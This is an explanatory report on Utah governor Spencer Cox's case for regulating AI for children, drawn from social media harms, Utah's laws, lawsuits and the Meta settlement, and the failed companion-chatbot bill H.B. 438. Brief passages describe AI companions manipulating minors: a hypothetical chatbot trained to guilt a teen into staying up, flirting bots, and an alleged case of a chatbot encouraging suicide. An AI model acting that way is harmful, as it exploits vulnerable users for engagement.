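# Spencer Cox on AI and the lessons of social media harms to children

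## What does Cox say went wrong with social media, and what does he conclude for AI?

Spencer Cox is the second-term Republican governor of Utah and previously ran a telecom company. Many people outside Utah know him for "Disagree Better", a campaign that Deseret News (2026) describes as an effort to improve political dialogue. He is also one of the harshest critics of social media in American politics.

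Cox says social media companies earn money by keeping people on their apps, and that they built software that did this well enough to harm children, who developed anxiety, depression and eating disorders and in some cases killed themselves. He says the companies knew about the harm and carried on. Governments took the companies at their word and did very little for a decade or more. Chatbots can now talk to a child the way a friend or a lover would, so they can exploit the same weaknesses more directly. Cox concludes that lawmakers should set rules for children's use of AI while the products are still new, but not that anyone should stop building AI.

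### A change of mind

Cox was once optimistic about social media. In his keynote at the Utah AI Summit on 2 December 2025, he recalled speaking on college campuses about the Arab Spring, the uprisings that spread through the Arab world from late 2010 and that protesters organized partly over social media. He dated those talks to 2011 and 2012, according to TechBuzz (2025). According to KSL's *Humankind reckoning* (2025), he described himself in those years as a "true tech optimist" who told students that social media would solve their problems and bring the world together. TechBuzz also quotes him as saying he had been wrong, "maybe more wrong than about anything else in my life". The evidence for the talks is Cox's own memory thirteen or fourteen years later, so it is hard to judge how strongly he praised the technology at the time.

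The optimism had gone well before that speech. On 9 July 2023 he told *Face the Nation* that new research showed "a causal link", not just a correlation, between social media use and suicide, anxiety, depression and self-harm. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2023), he also cites "very clear evidence", some of it leaked, that Meta and others knew their products harmed children and tried to hide it. By then Utah had passed its first limits on minors' use of social media, and Cox was promising the lawsuits that followed. TechBuzz reported that at an AI policy summit before the 2025 one, he asked the technologists present to think about human nature and how devastating their inventions could be.

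Cox's language hardened in the autumn of 2025. On 14 September, after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in Utah, he called the algorithms "evil" and blamed social media for political violence as well (Ma, 2025, *Utah governor blasts ‘conflict entrepreneurs’ and tech giants that ‘hack our brains’*).

Cox made the charge most bluntly in his December keynote. "However much you hate social media, you do not hate it enough," he said. He accused the companies of giving daughters eating disorders, sons a pornography addiction and grandchildren anxiety and depression, and said many of those children had taken their own lives. "And they did it knowingly," he added, according to KSL. He said the companies had studied the results and lawsuits were now revealing those studies.

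In the keynote, Cox said the companies had acted "intentionally", which goes further than his 2023 accusation that they hid what they knew and failed to fix it. He doesn't distinguish between knowing about harm and intending it. A company that reads a study showing that its product harms some teenagers, and leaves the product unchanged, has acted knowingly, but it has not necessarily set out to hurt anybody.

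Later that month, Cox put the best lines from the speech into a two-minute video. Jonathan Haidt, the psychologist whose book *The Anxious Generation* ties smartphones to rising depression among children, wrote that nobody had been "more eloquent on the problem", Deseret News reported. Haidt later wrote the foreword to Cox's 2026 book, *Off Ramp*.

Utah's officials tell the same story much more gently in *About the Initiative*, a page for the Pro-Human AI Initiative, which Cox launched in the keynote. They praise social media's power to connect people before turning to "addictive features" such as infinite scrolling (a feed that never ends) and algorithmic curation. Cox means algorithmic curation when he attacks "the algorithms".

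### How an engagement-driven algorithm works

An engagement-driven algorithm is software that chooses what a user sees next by predicting what will keep her watching, clicking or replying. The app records what she does, down to how many seconds she spends on each post. A statistical model uses those records to estimate how she would respond to each post the app could show next. The app ranks the posts by that estimate and shows her the top one. Then it records what she did, adjusts the estimates and starts again.

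In a hypothetical example, a 14-year-old opens a video app that has two one-minute videos ready for her, one about repairing a bicycle and one about losing weight fast.

| Video | Predicted watch time | What happens | Next prediction for similar videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair | 15 seconds | The app does not show it | 15 seconds |
| Fast weight loss | 40 seconds | She watches for 56 seconds | 48 seconds |

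The app shows the weight-loss video because its estimate for that video is 40 seconds, compared with 15 for the bicycle video. She watches for 56 seconds. Suppose the app moves its estimate halfway toward the actual watch time: 40 + ½ × (56 − 40) = 48. The bicycle video's estimate stays at 15 because she never saw it. The gap between the two grows from 25 seconds to 33, so the app is even less likely to show her the bicycle video next time.

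The calculation doesn't measure whether the video did her any good, or even whether she liked it, so watching in alarm counts the same as watching with pleasure. Nobody at the company had to decide that teenage girls should see diet videos. Real feeds are more complicated. They score huge numbers of posts, combine watch time with predicted clicks and replies, and try out unfamiliar material now and then. Companies can also lower the scores of content they want less of, so they have some control over what the loop ends up showing people.

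Cox described the same loop in an interview with Amanpour and Company, *Utah Governor Spencer Cox on Trump, Charlie Kirk and the Politics* (2026), which aired on 8 September. He said that the software tracks how long people look at a picture or a post and feeds them more of the same. He called the result addictive "by design" and the work of some of the world's best psychologists. As an example, he said that after deleting X from his phone the previous December, he found himself reaching for the missing button 40 times a day. His experience is evidence of a habit in one middle-aged politician, but it is weaker evidence about children and, by itself, no evidence of what the designers intended.

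He complains that such systems harm children and divide people. At Harvard on 28 January 2026, he said that algorithms tuned to political identity "just tear us apart", as quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *A start in bridging divisiveness*. The loop makes the second complaint at least plausible. If anger holds a user's attention, posts that make her angry will score well, whether or not anyone wanted an angrier public.

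Cox says he objects to how social media delivers material, not to what people post. He spoke by video to the Cambridge Disinformation Summit on 8 April 2026, where several participants wanted governments to define and remove false content, and told them that governments should stay out of that. He argued that letting people say what they like is different from feeding them material "because I know I can get you addicted". He compared Utah's approach to how the United States had dealt with tobacco and opioid companies.

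Deseret News (2026) put this to David Inserra, a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute who used to work on content policy at Meta. Inserra called the tobacco comparison "deeply, deeply flawed", because social media has no physical effect like that of nicotine and does a lot of good. He also rejected Cox's distinction between speech and delivery. He said that choosing which posts to show is itself speech, and that the Supreme Court protects it as it protects a newspaper's choices. This second objection is harder for Cox to answer. His distinction is real, since a law could forbid ranking by predicted watch time without mentioning any topic or opinion. But how the software works doesn't settle whether the Constitution lets a state pass such a law, which is a question for judges.

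### From feeds to chatbots

Cox was applying the lesson to AI months before the keynote. On 12 June 2025, he and Margaret Woolley Busse, who heads Utah's Department of Commerce, published an op-ed about the state's AI policy, *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (Cox and Busse, 2025). They argued that early inaction on social media had led to invasive data collection and to opaque algorithms that had "contributed to mental health challenges", especially among young people. They wrote that these outcomes were not inevitable but "the result of delayed, fragmented policymaking." By 28 November he was gloomier, telling the NPR host Steve Inskeep that "AI's going to be even worse" (Inskeep, 2025, *Utah Gov. Spencer Cox says states should retain power to regulate AI*).

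Cox explained why he expects AI to be worse in a *National Review* op-ed he wrote with Busse and Jefferson Moss, the head of his economic development office. Utah's Pro-Human AI Initiative's *News & Media* dates it to 18 December 2025. "We cannot afford to repeat the mistakes we made with social media," they wrote, as quoted in Utah Policy's *America needs AI that is pro-human*. They linked the unchecked growth of social media to soaring anxiety, depression, self-harm and loneliness among young people. They argued that AI could reach further into a child's life because it can "mimic human relationships" and manipulate people in a more personalized way than earlier technology could. The harms they listed as already under way included AI companions (chatbots that people use as a friend, partner or confidant) that offer teenagers romantic or sexual content.

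A social media feed can only select from existing posts, and it has to infer a girl's worries from how long she spends on each one. With a chatbot, she describes her worries in her own words, and it writes a reply just for her.

Whether the chatbot uses that knowledge to keep her talking depends on what its maker earns from her time. A company that sells advertising has the same motive as a social network. A company that charges a flat monthly fee has a weaker motive, though it still wants her to renew. Cox mostly takes the motive for granted, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another speaker at the December summit, tied his warning to advertising. He described a chatbot that seems like a best friend and takes up as much of a person's time as possible in order to serve ads.

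He repeated the comparison in an interview that Semafor published on 8 June 2026. "We made this mistake with social media companies," he said, adding that they had asked for trust and then went on to "destroy a generation of kids". He also recalled a governors' meeting in July 2025 at which the investor Mark Cuban spoke enthusiastically about AI in education while the teachers and parents in the room, Cox among them, looked terrified. He said protecting children was the one part of AI policy on which the parties strongly agreed. Semafor added that some of the research on technology and children remains contested.

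"Destroy a generation" is a much stronger claim than "contributed to mental health challenges", and the two are only a year apart. Cox tends to make the stronger claim when he speaks and the weaker one when he writes with colleagues. The weaker claim is enough for his argument, because if social media seriously harmed even a minority of children, and governments could have reduced that harm by acting sooner, he has a reason to act sooner on AI.

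Cox calls for less government action than his rhetoric suggests. In the December keynote he said that government should not tell companies how to develop AI, but that once a company gives a child a sexualized chatbot, "then it's my business and it's the government's business" (Cabrera, 2025, *‘States must act’*). He made the same distinction in Washington in February 2026. According to Route Fifty's *Republican governor asserts states' right to legislate AI* (2026), he backed the race against China to build better models but said states have the power to keep such chatbots away from children.

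On 11 May 2026, McKay Coppins of *The Atlantic* pressed Cox on why, after warning about Big Tech, he supported a large AI data center in rural Box Elder County. Cox answered that he would get rid of social media and smartphones altogether if he could, but that blocking a data center in one county only moves it somewhere else. He said that AI might help cure cancer, that the country must not let China get ahead, and that legislation was the way to deal with the harms. So he applies the lesson of social media to what companies may offer children, and not to the pace of AI development.

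### The argument laid out

Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. Social media companies profit from attention, so they build products that capture it.
2. The products harmed children, and the companies knew.
3. Governments trusted the companies and waited, which let the harm spread.
4. AI can exploit the same weaknesses in a more personal way.
5. Therefore rules to protect children from AI must come early.

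Cox claims that the companies profit from attention, that their products harm children, and that the companies knew about the harm. All three are factual claims, and hardly anyone disputes the first for services funded by advertising. The other two call for different evidence. Psychologists can study whether the products hurt children, but only internal documents and testimony can show what executives knew, so Cox could be right about one and wrong about the other.

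How long legislators waited is easier to check than whether the delay harmed children. Cox has put the delay at "decades" (14 September 2025, in Bloomberg Government's *Utah Governor Blasts ‘Evil’ Social Media After Kirk Killing*) and at "a decade, at least" (11 May 2026, to Coppins). The shorter figure fits his account better, since his campus talks came about eleven years before Utah's first law. But his claim also assumes that earlier laws would have spared children the harm, which nobody can observe because legislators didn't pass them. Writers at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, whose criticism Deseret News summarized, think he blames technology for problems with cultural and ideological causes. If they are right, earlier laws would have changed little.

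Claims about how AI will affect children are partly predictions. Chatbots that flirt with teenagers already exist, but researchers can find out whether they will do more damage than social media feeds did only as children use them. Cox does not want to wait for that evidence.

Cox's conclusion is a policy judgment that rests on two others. The first is that protecting children is the state's job. It "is and always has been the purview of government", he said in the keynote, according to Deseret News; the *Reason* writers would leave much of that job to parents. He also has to believe that a rule made too early does less harm than one made too late. Yet he and Busse had warned in June 2025 that premature or overly broad regulation can stifle promising inventions, and six months later he wrote in *National Review* that "Guardrails do not slow innovation." Both statements can be true for a narrow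 rule, such as a ban on sexualized chatbots for children, because very little of value is lost if the rule turns out to be unnecessary. The June warning applies more to broader rules.

Cox has since moved toward broader rules. In a letter of 14 September 2026, he called for a national framework to govern AI companies and wrote that AI must be "human-guided" and "human-controlled" (Huntsman, 2026, *Governor Cox Calls On AI Framework*). He also wanted mandatory safety reports, at a time when President Trump was dismissing concern about AI as a "HOAX" (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). The part of the social media story that supports such rules is the accusation Cox was already making in 2023, that companies learned their products were dangerous and kept it to themselves. The effects of feeds on teenagers give the rules little direct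 support.

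## How have Utah's social media laws and lawsuits fared?

Utah's lawsuits against social media companies have fared much better than its new laws. Since 2023, the state has passed laws about minors' accounts and sued companies under existing consumer protection law. The legislature repealed the first new law before it took effect, and a federal judge blocked its replacement. But in August 2026, Meta settled with Utah and 46 other states, agreeing to pay at least $12.2 billion and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for children.

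### The 2023 Act and its replacement

Cox signed S.B. 152 and H.B. 311, together known as the Social Media Regulation Act, on 23 March 2023. They covered networks with more than five million users and were due to take effect on 1 March 2024.

S.B. 152 would have required companies to verify the age of every user in Utah, including adults, and close the accounts of people whose age they couldn't verify. Anyone under 18 would have needed a parent's consent to open an account, and the parent would have had access to it. Companies would have had to lock minors out from 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. unless a parent agreed otherwise. The law would also have barred companies from collecting data on what minors did or using an algorithm to recommend posts, groups or other users to them. MediaPost's *Utah Asks Court To Reinstate Social Media Restrictions* adds that companies could not have shown minors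 ads. Each violation would have carried a fine of $2,500.

H.B. 311 called for quarterly audits and set penalties of up to $250,000, plus $2,500 per user, for design features that addicted minors. It also let users sue. If the child was 16 or younger, the court would presume harm and the company would have to disprove it. Families would not have had to prove that an app damaged their particular child, which is the hardest part of such a case.

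NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta, Snap and X, sued in December 2023, and a group of Utah residents sued the following month. The state delayed the Act's start date to October 2024. In March 2024 the legislature repealed the Act and passed two new statutes. FIRE's *First Amended Complaint* (2024), which the free speech group filed for the residents, attributes the repeal to "manifest constitutional flaws" exposed by the two lawsuits. This is the plaintiffs' account, but the timing supports it. The Act's author, state senator Mike McKell, had also promised amendments after NetChoice challenged a similar law in Arkansas.

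The statute that ended up in court was the Minor Protection in Social Media Act, which the legislature passed as S.B. 194, the Utah Legislature's *Social Media Regulation Amendments* (2024). It was milder. Lawmakers dropped the night curfew and the need for a parent's consent to open an account. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024) sets out what remained:

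- Companies had to identify minors with at least 95% accuracy, and let users appeal by sending in documents.
- Minors' accounts had to start on the strictest privacy settings, so that only friends, and friends of friends, could see their posts or message them. Loosening those settings took a parent's consent.
- Companies had to turn off autoplay, endless scrolling and push notifications for minors.

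The fine was again up to $2,500 per violation. The listed features help keep a child in the app, but the list doesn't include ranking posts by predicted attention, which Cox complains about most.

### Two rulings in 2024

Chief Judge Robert Shelby, who heard both challenges, first ruled for Utah. NetChoice had argued that the limits on autoplay, scrolling and notifications conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Those features display users' posts, so NetChoice said Utah was punishing companies for other people's content. Shelby rejected the argument on 22 July 2024 because Utah had banned the features regardless of what they displayed, as Axios reported in *Judge tosses part of social media giants' lawsuit over Utah age rules*. Cox called the ruling "great news for Utah". The Electronic Privacy Information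 Center, a privacy group, also welcomed it, and its *Utah Federal District Court Beats Back NetChoice's Typically Overbroad Section 230 Arguments* (2024) treats the ruling as support for regulating design without regulating content.

The First Amendment claims were still pending, and on 10 September Shelby issued a preliminary injunction, which stops the state from enforcing the Act while the case continues. To get the injunction, NetChoice had to show that it was likely to win.

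Shelby started from the Supreme Court's decision that July in *Moody v. NetChoice*, which treats a company's choices about which posts to display, and how, as the company's own expression. David Inserra's objection to Cox rests on the same idea. But the justices left open how far that principle covers a feed that responds only to what users do online, so *Moody* doesn't settle whether the kind of algorithm Cox attacks counts as expression.

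The next question was whether the Act was content-based, meaning that it treated speech differently depending on what was said. The Act applied only to services that let users "interact socially" and had certain other features, such as profiles and lists of connections. Utah said this definition described how a site was built, but Shelby thought it described a subject, because it separated social speech from news, sport or shopping. He compared it to a town's sign rules that the Supreme Court had struck down for treating political signs differently from signs giving directions to an event.

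A content-based law has to pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must prove it has a compelling reason for the law and has restricted no more speech than necessary. Shelby found Utah's evidence insufficient because the state's lawyers had not shown him "a clear, causal relationship" between minors' use of social media and harm to their mental health, though Cox had claimed a causal link on television the year before. The lawyers had submitted one report and a declaration from the psychologist Jean Twenge. The report, a 2023 advisory from the US Surgeon General, warned of serious risks but also described benefits and said that robust independent safety research did not yet exist. Shelby read most of the studies Twenge cited as showing only correlation, and the rest as limited to certain groups, such as teenage girls, or certain problems, such as body image.

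He had several objections to the fit between the Act and its purpose as well:

- Utah had not shown that parental controls were inadequate, only that many parents didn't use them.
- Nobody had produced evidence that making a teenager press "play" would cut the time she spent on an app. The Act left her free to stay on as long as she liked.
- The Act covered too little. A teenager could get a sports alert from ESPN but not the identical alert from X, and could autoplay videos on Disney+ but not on YouTube.
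- It also covered too much. Dreamwidth, a small blogging site without endless scrolling or push notifications, would have had to comply.

Some of these problems are easier to fix than others, because a legislature can rewrite a definition and a state can bring better studies to trial. But a broader law that also covered ESPN and Disney+ would restrict more speech and so be harder to defend in other ways. Cox told reporters he was disappointed but that the fight was "a battle worth waging" (Fortune, 2024).

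The residents' case shows how the Act might have cut some minors off from help. One plaintiff, Jessica Christensen, escaped a polygamous family at 15 and now hears through social media from minors who want to leave abusive homes. Under the Act's default settings, a child with no connection to her account could not have messaged her unless a parent agreed to change them. Shelby never decided whether that was constitutional. He dismissed the residents' claims because the Act regulated companies rather than users, and it was unclear whether blocking it would preserve minors' access. The residents had 30 days to ask to try again.

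He did observe that requiring age checks for everyone burdens adults' access to lawful speech. The residents also complained that the Act replaced parents' judgment with "what the State thinks parents ought to want", a phrase they took from a Supreme Court decision on violent video games. On appeal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union and five other organizations filed a brief supporting NetChoice.

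### The appeal

Utah appealed the injunction to the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers the state (No. 24-4100). In its brief, Utah compared the apps' addictive features to nicotine and casino design, and argued that the features were unrelated to what users posted. At the hearing on 20 November 2025, the judges focused on the definition, according to Bloomberg Law's *Utah Social Media Law Appeals Panel Ponders 'Covered Websites'* (2025).

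Utah's deputy solicitor general, Erin Middleton, told the judges that the definition "does not differentiate between any topic, message or purpose". Judge Jerome Holmes replied that content and function "aren't binary", since a rule about a site's structure can capture content (Welsch, *Utah urges court to reinstate social media law for minors*). Scott Keller, for NetChoice, said the law burdened "all adults, not just minors". In December a federal court in Louisiana found a similar definition content-based. The Utah Attorney General's Office (2025) argued in a letter to the Tenth Circuit that Louisiana's law was different because it started with a general definition and then exempted certain services.

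The Tenth Circuit had not ruled by late May 2026, and there is no sign of a decision since. The injunction appears to still be in force, more than two years after Shelby issued it.

Utah's chances look better than they did at the hearing, because other appeals courts have recently sided with states. On 18 June 2026 a divided Sixth Circuit revived an Ohio law that requires parental consent for children under 16, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Revives Ohio's Social Media Limits for Minors* (2026). Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports that the Eleventh Circuit has since let Florida enforce its limits. On 15 October the Eleventh Circuit also rejected NetChoice's challenge to Georgia's law, which combines age checks, parental consent and limits on targeted ads.

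The Georgia decision is narrow and did not hold that the law was constitutional. NetChoice had asked the court to strike down the whole law, so it had to show that the law had a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) quotes the judges' complaint that NetChoice had not even supplied a full list of its members that the law covered. Utah could make the same complaint about NetChoice's evidence, but Shelby's answer was that both sides in his case agreed about whom the Act covered, and each treated it as valid or invalid in all its applications. The Tenth Circuit doesn't have to follow either court.

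### The lawsuits against TikTok, Meta and Snap

While its laws were stalled, Utah also sued companies under its ordinary consumer protection law, which forbids businesses to deceive customers or treat them unconscionably (grossly unfairly). *Social media litigation*, from the Utah Attorney General's Office, lists four such suits against three companies. In all four, the state argues that a company can break that law by designing a product to encourage compulsive use by minors or by misleading families about its safety.

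Utah filed its first social media lawsuit, against TikTok, on 10 October 2023, after going to court that summer to make the company hand over records. The state alleges that TikTok misrepresented its app's safety and used powerful algorithms to encourage addictive use by children.

Utah filed a second suit against TikTok on 3 June 2024, over the app's live video feature, TikTok LIVE. The state alleges that LIVE exposed minors to sexual exploitation and that TikTok knew. In January 2025, the state published more of its complaint after a judge ordered some of the redacted passages made public. The newly public parts allege that hundreds of thousands of children aged 13 to 15 got around the age limit, and that much of the revenue from virtual gifts came from transactions for sexual content. They also quote an internal TikTok document: "We've created an environment that encourages sexual content."

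TikTok replied that the state "cherry-picks misleading quotes and outdated documents" and pointed to its screen time limits for teenagers and its rules for live video, according to KSL's *Utah accuses TikTok of knowing about risks to children*. Cox said the passages were "not just allegations of negligence" but evidence of a deliberate choice. Utah's lawyers selected these extracts, and a court would need to read them in context before deciding who is right.

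Utah then sued **Meta** on 24 October 2023, alleging that the company had intentionally designed Facebook and Instagram to keep children on them longer while playing down mental health risks it knew about. Meta says it has worked for years to support teenagers and their parents, and points to the teen accounts with automatic protections that it introduced in 2024. In March 2026, before Utah's case came to trial, New Mexico won a verdict against Meta. Cox said that month's rulings against social media companies "affirm" Utah's approach, Deseret News (2026) reported. The rulings were encouraging for Utah but did not decide its own claims.

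Utah sued **Snap**, the maker of Snapchat, on 30 June 2025. This is the only one of the four suits that also concerns chatbots. Utah says the chatbots and the rest of the app's design add to compulsive use among minors. Welsch notes that Snap has sued the state in a separate case. Utah was still pursuing both TikTok suits and the Snap suit in late August 2026.

### The Meta settlement

Meta's trial in Salt Lake City was due to start in November 2026. On 26 August the company settled with Utah, 46 other states, the District of Columbia and three US territories.

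News reports put Meta's settlement at anything from $12 billion to $18 billion, mostly because part of the money depends on Meta's competitors. Under the official terms for Utah, Meta guarantees the states $12.2 billion and pays up to $17.1 billion in total if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept substantially similar changes to their products (Tibbitts, 2026, *Utah Secures $12.2 Billion Settlement With Meta Over Child Safety Practices*). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) gives the same two totals. OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) rounds the $4.9 billion difference to $5 billion.

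KSL's *The next Big Tobacco?* gives the $18 billion figure. It says 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar limits and together paying the states a matching sum, and it doesn't mention Snap. The American Enterprise Institute puts that matching sum at about $5.3 billion. If that is 30% of the total, the total is about $17.7 billion, which may explain the $18 billion figure. The attorneys general's figure of $17.1 billion is safer to use, and the competitors' payments would come on top of it.

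Utah's share is $212 million over ten years and could rise to $301 million. Cox wants the legislature to spend the money on youth programs.

The product changes resemble what Utah had tried to get by statute, and in some ways go further:

| | 2023 Act (repealed) | 2024 Act (blocked) | Meta settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Networks with over five million users | Social media services generally | Instagram and Facebook |
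| Age checks | Every user in Utah | 95% accuracy in identifying minors | Stronger checks on young users |
| Parents | Consent needed to open an account | Consent needed to loosen privacy settings | Better parental controls |
| Night | Locked 10:30 p.m. to 6:30 a.m. unless a parent agrees | No lock | Locked midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Daily limit | None | None | Two hours across both apps |
| Personalized feed | Banned for minors | Allowed | Minors can choose a feed that isn't personalized |

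Meta must also interrupt minors with breaks after 15, 60 and 90 minutes of continuous use, and stop sending them notifications during school hours and late at night. It must restrict beauty filters and visible "like" counts, and strengthen its controls on content that promotes eating disorders, suicide or self-harm. FOX 13 News' *Meta settles social media lawsuit with Utah, other states* (2026) reports that an independent auditor and the states will check whether the changes work.

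The two-hour limit lasts five years. If the competitors adopt comparable terms, it becomes one hour on each app for ten years. A teenager who uses both apps equally would still get two hours a day, but one who uses only Instagram would get one hour instead of two.

Cox told KSL he felt "more than vindicated" because the companies could have made these changes years earlier and instead "tied us up in court". He was happiest about the age checks, but he had wanted to "turn the algorithms off completely for kids," he told FOX 13 News. "We didn't get that far." Minors will have to opt in to a feed that doesn't use their data, so most teenagers will probably stay on the engagement-driven algorithm. Cox still advises parents to keep children off these apps as long as they can.

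He is right that the settlement undermines any claim that such limits are impractical, at least for a company of Meta's size. But the settlement isn't evidence that the limits will make children healthier. Shelby's complaint that nobody had measured the effect of such restrictions still applies, although the audits may eventually provide some of that data.

A federal judge in California approved the deal for 29 states the day it was announced, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Utah's suit was in state court and needed separate approval. Judge Thaddeus May cancelled the remaining hearings and deadlines within hours, but public reports don't make clear whether he has since approved the settlement. KSL's *What Meta settlement actually changes for Utah kids* quotes an estimate from Margaret Woolley Busse, whose department brought the case, that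 most changes would take effect in about six months, which would be around the end of February 2027.

### Why the lawsuits got further

Utah's consumer protection law applies to car dealers as well as Instagram. It doesn't single out sites where people "interact socially", so the state could use it without the definition that led Shelby to block the 2024 Act. Each suit also accuses one company of particular conduct, which the state can try to prove from that company's own records. And a company facing trial can agree to restrictions that a legislature might not have the power to impose. Meta accepted a night lock and a daily time limit, neither of which was in the 2024 Act.

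Lawsuits are slow, however, and they bind only the companies that lose or settle. The Meta case took 34 months to settle, and a Utah teenager who reaches her two-hour limit on Instagram can still open TikTok. Meta made the same point when it called on its competitors to adopt the terms. The settlement also avoided a trial in Utah, so the state never had to prove in court there that Meta knowingly harmed children.

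## What does Cox want done about AI companions and children?

Cox wants states to regulate the AI products that companies offer children, and to leave the building of AI models mostly alone. Utah has one law along those lines, on mental health chatbots, which Cox signed in 2025. Two bills that went further failed in the legislature in 2026. The state Senate voted down rules for AI companions, and a bill on safety plans stalled in the state House amid opposition from the White House.

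### Where the line falls

At the December 2025 summit, Cox said government should act on both sexualized chatbots and addictive companion apps aimed at teenagers, Deseret News reported. The companion apps are harder to fix, since a company can block sexual content without changing much else, but a chatbot may be addictive because of how the company trained it.

Suppose the maker of a companion app trains its model to prefer replies that lead to longer conversations. A 15-year-old types that she has to go to bed. Users like her typically send one more message if the model wishes them good night, but ten if it asks whether they are upset with it. Training that rewards longer conversations makes the model more likely to ask that question next time. The question isn't sexual, and a filter for forbidden topics wouldn't catch it.

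A state could make the app show reminders or lock after an hour, which wouldn't require changing the model. It could also forbid companies to offer minors a chatbot that tries to prolong conversations. That rule would govern a product children use, so it seems to be the kind Cox wants government to make. But the company would have to retrain the model, give it different instructions or build a separate one for minors, so the state would also be changing how the company develops AI.

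Lawmakers in other states have proposed similar rules. Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) describes a plan to ban "manipulative engagement techniques" that prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot. A New York bill would have required reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank that considers such bills overregulation, points out that people had the same fears about television, video games and social media, though Cox would answer that they were right about social media.

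Cox's line works better if the state decides what a product may do to a child and the company decides how to build one that complies. Cox hasn't put it that way, but it fits his record. The 2024 social media law he defended would have restricted design features such as autoplay. Margaret Woolley Busse, whose department oversees the state's AI office, takes a similar view. She told a panel in March 2026 that Utah regards AI algorithms as product features, not protected speech, according to Deseret News (2026). She added that the state should regulate how companies deploy AI, not how they develop the underlying technology.

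### Pro-human AI

Cox wants what he calls "pro-human" AI, and he has two principles for it. It should be human-guided, meaning that people stay in control of it and its makers don't mislead them or hide how it works. It should also be human-enhancing, meaning that it adds to what people can do and brings them closer to each other, "not just connecting people with robots or machines".

A companion that tells a lonely 13-year-old it missed her all day probably fails the first test, because it misleads her about what she is talking to. It fails the second if she spends less time with her friends as a result. A chatbot that helps her prepare for a difficult talk with her mother could pass both.

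Most of Utah's Pro-Human AI Initiative concerns jobs, research and state agencies, but two of its six areas, public protection and education, bear directly on children. Public protection includes making it clear when users are dealing with a bot or a deepfake. In education, the state wants AI to support students and teachers without taking over the classroom. The principles carry no penalties, and Cox looked to the legislature's 2026 session for rules on AI companions.

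### The AI office and H.B. 452

Utah already had an office that could develop such rules, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024. The office studies how people use AI and recommends laws. It can also give a company temporary relief from existing rules while the company tries out a product. Mental health was one of the first subjects the office studied, and that research led to H.B. 452.

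Cox signed H.B. 452 in late March 2025. *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (Gluck, 2025) lists it as one of three AI bills he signed that month. The law requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to disclose information to users, protect users' personal data and limit advertising in the chat. MLex notes that a company with a detailed safeguard policy gets an affirmative defense, which means it can escape liability by proving that it took the required steps.

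The law is narrow, as Cox and Busse had said they wanted AI rules to be. It covers mental health chatbots, but a teenager may confide just as much in an app marketed as a boyfriend.

### The companion chatbot bill, H.B. 438

State representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, tried to close that gap with H.B. 438. The first version, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), would have required companies to estimate how much people used their companions, let outsiders evaluate their safety measures, and report publicly on both. The House passed a later version by 68 votes to 1 on 20 February. According to *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026), that version would have required an hourly reminder telling minors that they were not talking to a human and should take a break. The reminder would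 also have warned that companions may not be suitable for them.

Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore proposed the final text on the evening of 5 March. The engagement estimates and outside evaluations were gone, and the reminders would have come every three hours. California had chosen the same interval for minors the previous autumn. In the text on the Utah Legislature's site, a chatbot counts as a companion only if it meets all three of these conditions:

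- Its maker designed it to use personal data from earlier conversations, and to simulate an ongoing relationship or suggest that it has feelings, memories or opinions.
- Its maker designed it to ask emotional or social questions that a task doesn't require, or that put a longer conversation ahead of finishing the task.
- It presents itself as mainly useful for companionship or an emotional relationship.

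The third condition in H.B. 438 would probably have excluded ChatGPT, which OpenAI offers as a general assistant, even when a teenager used it as a friend. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who first used ChatGPT for homework and later talked to it about his mental health. His family is suing OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot encouraged his suicide.

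For users of any age, companies would have had to stop companions from encouraging suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and to refer anyone who expressed such thoughts to a crisis service. The rules for minors went further:

- Companies could not give minors sexual or other material that Utah law defines as harmful to them.
- They had to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from encouraging sexual conduct, drug use, eating disorders or dangerous stunts.
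- They could not sell minors' personal data, and needed a parent's consent to target ads at them.
- They had to give parents tools to set time limits, control the chatbot's memory of past conversations or turn off access.

The parental tools fit the views of Utah voters polled by the Sutherland Institute, a conservative think tank in the state. About 80% said monitoring a child's AI use was mainly the parents' job, and only 3% said it was the state government's. But 87% wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses, so most evidently thought parents needed help.

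The final text did not require age checks. It let the state write standards for them, and a company that met the standards would not have been liable for breaking the rules on minors. Lawmakers probably meant to protect a company that mistook a child for an adult, but the wording is broader. Read literally, it would have let a company check a user's age properly, learn that she was 14, give her sexual material anyway and still avoid liability under the act. The state could have fined companies without this protection up to $2,500 per violation, and a court could have imposed up to $50,000 for defying an order.

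The bill didn't forbid the bedtime trick in the hypothetical app, though designing a chatbot to prolong conversations helped make it a companion under the bill's definition. Lawmakers instead told the AI office to study ways to limit users' emotional attachment and report back in November 2026.

That study requirement failed with the rest of the bill, which never reached Cox for a signature or veto. The Senate rejected the bill on 5 March by 15 votes to 12, according to the Better Utah Institute, a group that tracks the state's bills. Flowers (2026), the secretary of the Senate, notified the House the next day in a letter that gives no reason. The result was a surprise, since the bill's Senate sponsor was the majority leader and House Speaker Mike Schultz had said the House would move it forward "for sure".

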